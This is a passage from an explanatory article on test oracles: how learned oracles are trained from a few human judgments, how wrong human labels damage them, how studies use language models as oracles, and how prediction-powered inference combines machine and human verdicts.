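2. Pick a known failing test at random, change some of its numbers, for example by adding 1, and run the program on the new input.
3. If the current oracle predicts a failure, show the input and output to the user. If it predicts a pass, train 20 slightly different versions of the oracle, and show the test if at least half of them predict a failure. Otherwise, discard the test.
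4. Add the user's answer to the labelled tests and train the oracle again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the user has answered a set number of questions or ten minutes have passed.

To make the 20 versions in step 3, the tool alters the new test ten more times. For each altered test, it trains one version as if the user had called the output right and another as if they had called it wrong. If a single imagined answer often changes the prediction from pass to fail, the oracle has so far learned little about that kind of input, and a real answer will be useful.

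Changing a failing test slightly produces new failures far more often than picking random numbers does. When the researchers changed each side of (2, 2, 2) by at most 1, three of the ten new tests exposed the fault: (2, 2, 1), (3, 3, 1) and (3, 3, 3). Three random 64-bit numbers would almost never be equal.

The oracle only has to learn when this program is wrong, not how to classify triangles. The program is wrong when all three sides are equal but not 1, or when the first two are equal but not 1 and the third is 1. This rule is simple enough to learn from a few answers. Because the oracle learns only this rule, it may well overlook a different bug in the same program.

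### Accuracy after 20 answers

Böhme and colleagues tested the tool on 552 C programs from online programming contests, each with a real fault. Every program took a fixed number of numeric inputs and returned a number. A corrected version of each program replaced the human user, and an output was labeled wrong whenever it differed from the corrected version's output. With 10 to 30 labels, the oracle correctly classified 75% to 84% of the benchmark's tests for the median program.

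This is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the tests pass. The programs averaged 42 passing and 13 failing tests, so labeling every test as passing would be right about 76% of the time. But that would miss every failure, while LEARN2FIX caught nearly four-fifths of them for the median program.

In the journal version of *Human-In-The-Loop Automatic Program Repair*, Geethal, Böhme and Pham compared seven ways of training the oracle. The table shows the median results for three of them after 20 answers.

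| Training method | Tests judged correctly | Failing tests caught | Rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 89% | 80% | 76% |
| Constraint learner (used in 2019) | 82% | 77% | 59% |
| Support vector machine | 82% | 31% | 58% |

A decision tree sorts tests through a series of questions, such as whether the third side is greater than 1. Both the decision tree and the constraint learner must reproduce every label the user gave. A support vector machine may get some of those labels wrong to find a simpler pattern. With only 20 labels, it can misclassify the few failing tests as passing, which barely lowers its overall accuracy.

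The tool also tended to select failing tests for a person to judge. With decision trees, about 23% of the generated tests failed for the median program, compared with 62% of the tests the tool selected. If rare errors are easier to miss, as in visual search, a person judging the selected tests should miss a smaller share of errors than someone checking ordinary outputs.

Programs that process text need a different approach because the oracle has to recognise patterns of characters. Kapugama, Pham and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning for Semantic Bugs in String Processing Programs*, give the example of a vowel counter that ignores the letter "a" and so fails on "coverage". Their tool, GRAMMAR2FIX, first shortens the input by delta debugging, while the user judges the program's output for each shorter version. The program fails on "rage", "ra" and "a" but not on "cove"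 or "r", so five answers are enough to isolate the letter. The tool then learns a pattern that matches the failing inputs.

Across 329 faulty programs, GRAMMAR2FIX caught more than 96% of failing inputs for the median program, and more than 96% of its rejections were right. It needed a median of 42 answers from a person, which the researchers estimate would take less than three minutes, assuming four seconds per answer. At 30 seconds each, the answers would take 21 minutes.

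### One wrong answer in twenty

Geethal and colleagues also tried LEARN2FIX with real people. Six volunteers who knew enough geometry each used it on the triangle program for ten minutes, without seeing the program's code. They took between 2 and 40 seconds per question, including the time to supply the right answer when they called an output wrong. Five made no mistakes, and one rejected two correct outputs. Most received fewer than 20 questions, because fewer than 1% of the tests generated for this program failed and the tool needed time to find good ones.

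Most outputs are harder to judge than three small numbers and the name of a triangle. To test the effect of more human mistakes, the researchers returned to the 552 programs and reversed one, two or four of the simulated user's 20 answers (5%, 10% or 20%).

With one wrong label, the share of the oracle's rejections that were correct fell by about ten percentage points for the median program. With four wrong labels, the tool also became much worse at choosing questions, and for most programs it asked about fewer than half of the failures it had generated.

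Early mistakes do the most damage because later questions depend on earlier answers. If the user rejects a correct output, the tool treats that test as a failure and generates variations of it, most of which will also produce correct outputs. If the user accepts a wrong output, the tool loses a useful starting point for new tests.

The labelled tests can also guide an automatic repair tool, which edits the program until it passes them all. One such tool, GenProg, repaired about 16% of the programs when every label was right but only about 1% when one was wrong. Part of the reason is that GenProg gives a line a suspicion score of 1 if only failing tests run it, but 0.1 if any passing test also runs it. One wrongly accepted output can therefore steer GenProg away from the faulty line. Another repair tool, Angelix, uses a more gradual score and was affected much less.

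### Looking for the person's mistakes

*Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning* (Kapugama, 2025) presents ISONOISE, a tool meant to find the wrong labels after LEARN2FIX has finished. Asking the person to judge all 20 tests again would double the work, so ISONOISE looks for labels that don't fit with the others.

ISONOISE removes one labelled test, generates a variation of it, and labels that variation with the existing oracle. It then trains a new oracle on the variation and the remaining tests, and checks whether this oracle gives the removed test the same label as the person did. It does this 20 times for each test. If the two labels differ more than 15 times, it treats the person's label as suspect.

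Next, ISONOISE trains another oracle on the tests that aren't suspect. It goes through the suspect tests, starting with those that had the most disagreements, and asks the person to label a test again when the new oracle predicts a failure or contradicts the person's label. If the person changes an answer, ISONOISE corrects the label, retrains the original oracle and starts again. It stops when it finds no more mistakes in a round.

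Kapugama tested ISONOISE on the same 552 programs, with up to 20 questions each and wrong-label rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. For most programs, ISONOISE found more than 67% of the wrong labels. It did somewhat better with wrongly accepted outputs (over 70%) than with wrongly rejected ones (over 60%). The number of repeated questions was only slightly higher than the number of wrong labels. Some results refer to a rate of 30%, which the experiment's description doesn't mention, so it isn't clear which rate the highest figures belong to.

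If four labels are wrong, finding two-thirds of them still leaves one or two uncorrected, and a single wrong label was enough to harm the oracle in the earlier experiment. Kapugama did not measure how much the oracle improved after the corrections.

The test conditions were also unusually favourable. A program simulated the person and placed the wrong labels at random, and every repeated question received the right answer. Real mistakes often follow a pattern. For example, four of the ten variations on (2, 2, 2) were impossible triangles, such as (1, 2, 3), and the program being tested correctly identified them as impossible. Someone who forgets that any two sides must add up to more than the third would reject all four outputs.

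After ISONOISE removed one of those four wrong labels, the other three would still train the new oracle to classify the program's output for such triangles as wrong, so its verdict might well match the person's. Even if the tool repeated the question, the person would probably give the same answer. Kapugama suggests that people look more closely the second time, which should help with slips, and that somebody else could answer the repeated questions. A second person is more likely to help with a misunderstanding, provided they don't share it.

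### Where a language model's verdict comes from

LEARN2FIX starts with no information about triangles, but a language model has learned about them in training and can judge the first output it is given. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies of language models that write oracles or act as them, and sorts the studies by what could be cited to justify a verdict.

One of their examples is a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. It correctly returns "false" for 1900, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. A model could write the same assertion whether it took this rule from the function's documentation or recalled it from training, but a reviewer could check the assertion only against the documentation.

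The table shows the main source of authority in each study, how many studies had a model judge outputs, and how many included human review in reaching the verdict.

| Source of authority | Studies | Model judges outputs | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description of intended behaviour | 35 | 8 | 7 |
| The code or its existing tests | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| The model's own knowledge | 17 | 9 | 2 |
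| Criteria supplied by a person | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Another implementation | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| An earlier version of the program | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 83 | 22 | 11 |

Just over half of the studies (42) used no specification. Only 13% of all the studies included human review, as did only two of the 17 that relied on the model's own knowledge. A wrong verdict is hardest to notice in those 17, because there is no document or second program to check it against.

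These figures describe research designs, not how often companies check a model's verdicts. In 19 of the studies, researchers also inspected oracles by hand when evaluating them, which the last column doesn't count. Only 13 studies planted faults to test whether the oracles caught them. Weak or missing assertions, which lead to missed faults, were reported as a problem in 38 studies, while 11 reported assertions so strict that they reject correct behaviour.

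### Comparing a model's verdicts with people's

The review gives no general figure for how often machine judges are right. Mughal and Bilal did not combine the studies' results, because the measures differed too much and 53 of the 83 studies used their own benchmark.

The two researchers compared a model with human experts in their own work, though the task was to decide whether papers were relevant, not whether outputs were correct. Claude Opus 4.8 read the titles and abstracts of 2,245 papers and kept 178, with instructions to keep any it was unsure about. The researchers then judged all 178 and a random sample of 207 of the 2,067 rejected papers. They worked separately, without seeing the model's decisions, and then settled their differences.

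| | Researchers kept | Researchers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model kept | 114 | 64 |
| Model rejected (sample) | 1 | 206 |

Mughal and Bilal report that the model found 114 of the 115 relevant papers, or 99.1%. This figure is too high because it counts only the misses found in a sample containing a tenth of the 2,067 rejected papers. That sample contained one relevant paper, which suggests about ten among all the rejected papers, so the model probably found about 114 of 124, or 92%. This estimate is uncertain, and at the upper end of the review's margin of error, the model would have missed 55 relevant papers and found about two-thirds of the total.

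The researchers agreed with each other on 90% of the 385 papers they both judged, and the model's decisions matched their joint decision on 83%. When the model differed from them, it had nearly always kept a paper they had rejected, as one would expect from its instructions. A consistent bias like this is easier to deal with than scattered mistakes, because people can measure it by judging a small sample.

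### Correcting many machine verdicts with a few human ones

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine a large number of machine verdicts with a small number of human ones. Suppose a team wants to know what share of a program's outputs people would accept. A machine judges *N* outputs, and both a person and the machine judge another *n*. Let *f* be 1 if the machine accepts an output and 0 if it rejects it, and let *y* be the same for the person. The estimate is

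mean of *f* over the *N* outputs − mean of (*f* − *y*) over the *n* outputs

Suppose a machine accepts 78% of 10,000 outputs. On a separate set of 500, a person accepts 355 (71%) and the machine accepts 395 (79%). The machine's acceptance rate on that set is 8 percentage points too high, so we estimate that a person would accept 78% − 8% = 70% of the 10,000.

This estimate is correct on average, however poorly the machine judges. The first mean estimates the machine's acceptance rate, and the second estimates the machine's rate minus the person's. Subtracting the second from the first therefore gives an estimate of the person's rate.

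The quality of the machine does affect precision. The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

Var(*f* − *y*) / *n* + Var(*f*) / *N*

With human verdicts alone, the variance of the estimate would be Var(*y*) / *n*. If *N* is very large, the second term is close to zero, so the machine helps only if Var(*f* − *y*) is smaller than Var(*y*).

Suppose people accept 70% of outputs, so Var(*y*) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The machine disagrees with them on 15% of outputs but is unbiased, so it is too lenient on 7.5% (*f* − *y* = 1) and too strict on 7.5% (*f* − *y* = −1). The difference is 0 for the rest, which gives it a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.15. To get the same precision, the team therefore needs 0.15 / 0.21, or about 71%, as many human verdicts as it would without the machine.

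A machine that agrees with people 85% of the time thus replaces only 29% of their verdicts. The team would need 714 human verdicts instead of 1,000 if the machine judged enough outputs to make the second term negligible, or 794 if it judged only 10,000.

If the machine disagreed with people on more than 21% of outputs, the team would do better to ignore it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the machine's verdicts an adjustable weight *λ*. The estimate becomes

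mean of *y* + *λ* × (mean of *f* over the *N* outputs − mean of *f* over the *n* outputs)

A weight of 0 ignores the machine, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. For a very large *N*, the best weight is the covariance of *f* and *y* divided by Var(*f*). In the example, each judge accepts 70% of outputs, and 62.5% of outputs are accepted by both. The covariance is therefore 0.625 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.135, and the best weight is 0.135 / 0.21, or about 0.64. This weight reduces the variance per human verdict from the original method's 0.15 to 0.123, so the team needs 59% as many human verdicts as it would without the machine.

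The table repeats the calculation for other machines, again assuming that people accept 70% of outputs, each machine is unbiased and *N* is very large.

| Outputs on which machine and people disagree | Human verdicts needed, original method | Human verdicts needed, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 22% |
| 10% | 48% | 42% |
| 15% | 71% | 59% |
| 21% | 100% | 75% |
| 30% | 143% | 92% |

In practice, the team has to estimate the best weight from its own data, so a small sample would make the savings slightly less certain.

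The human sample has to represent the outputs that the machine judges, and the machine must not have learned from the same human verdicts. The 20 answers that train a LEARN2FIX oracle break both conditions, because the tool asks mostly about likely failures and fits the oracle to the replies. A team could use some verdicts for training and the rest for the correction, but that leaves fewer for each. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) shows how to use all the verdicts for both purposes, and in simulations this gave narrower margins of error than using half of them for training.

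### When the human verdicts are wrong

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the human labels "gold-standard", and their method counts every difference between machine and person as the machine's error. Suppose 10% of outputs are incorrect, and the people checking them are as accurate as the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment. As calculated earlier, they would reject 28.3% of the outputs. A perfect machine judge would reject 10%, and the method would change this to 28.3%. More machine verdicts would only make the team more certain of the wrong number, unless it also applied the earlier correction for human error.

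Mistakes that people and machines share are harder to detect, because they look like agreement. A machine that accepted the wrong assertion about `common` would match most of the programmers' verdicts on it. If this happened with many assertions, the estimate would have a narrow margin of error around the wrong value.

The team could sensibly use some of the time saved to recheck human verdicts. In the example with 714 human verdicts, the person and the machine would disagree on about 107 outputs. A second person could judge those, bringing the total to about 821 human verdicts, still fewer than the original 1,000. This should catch many of the first person's mistakes, but not the outputs that the first person and the machine both misjudged.
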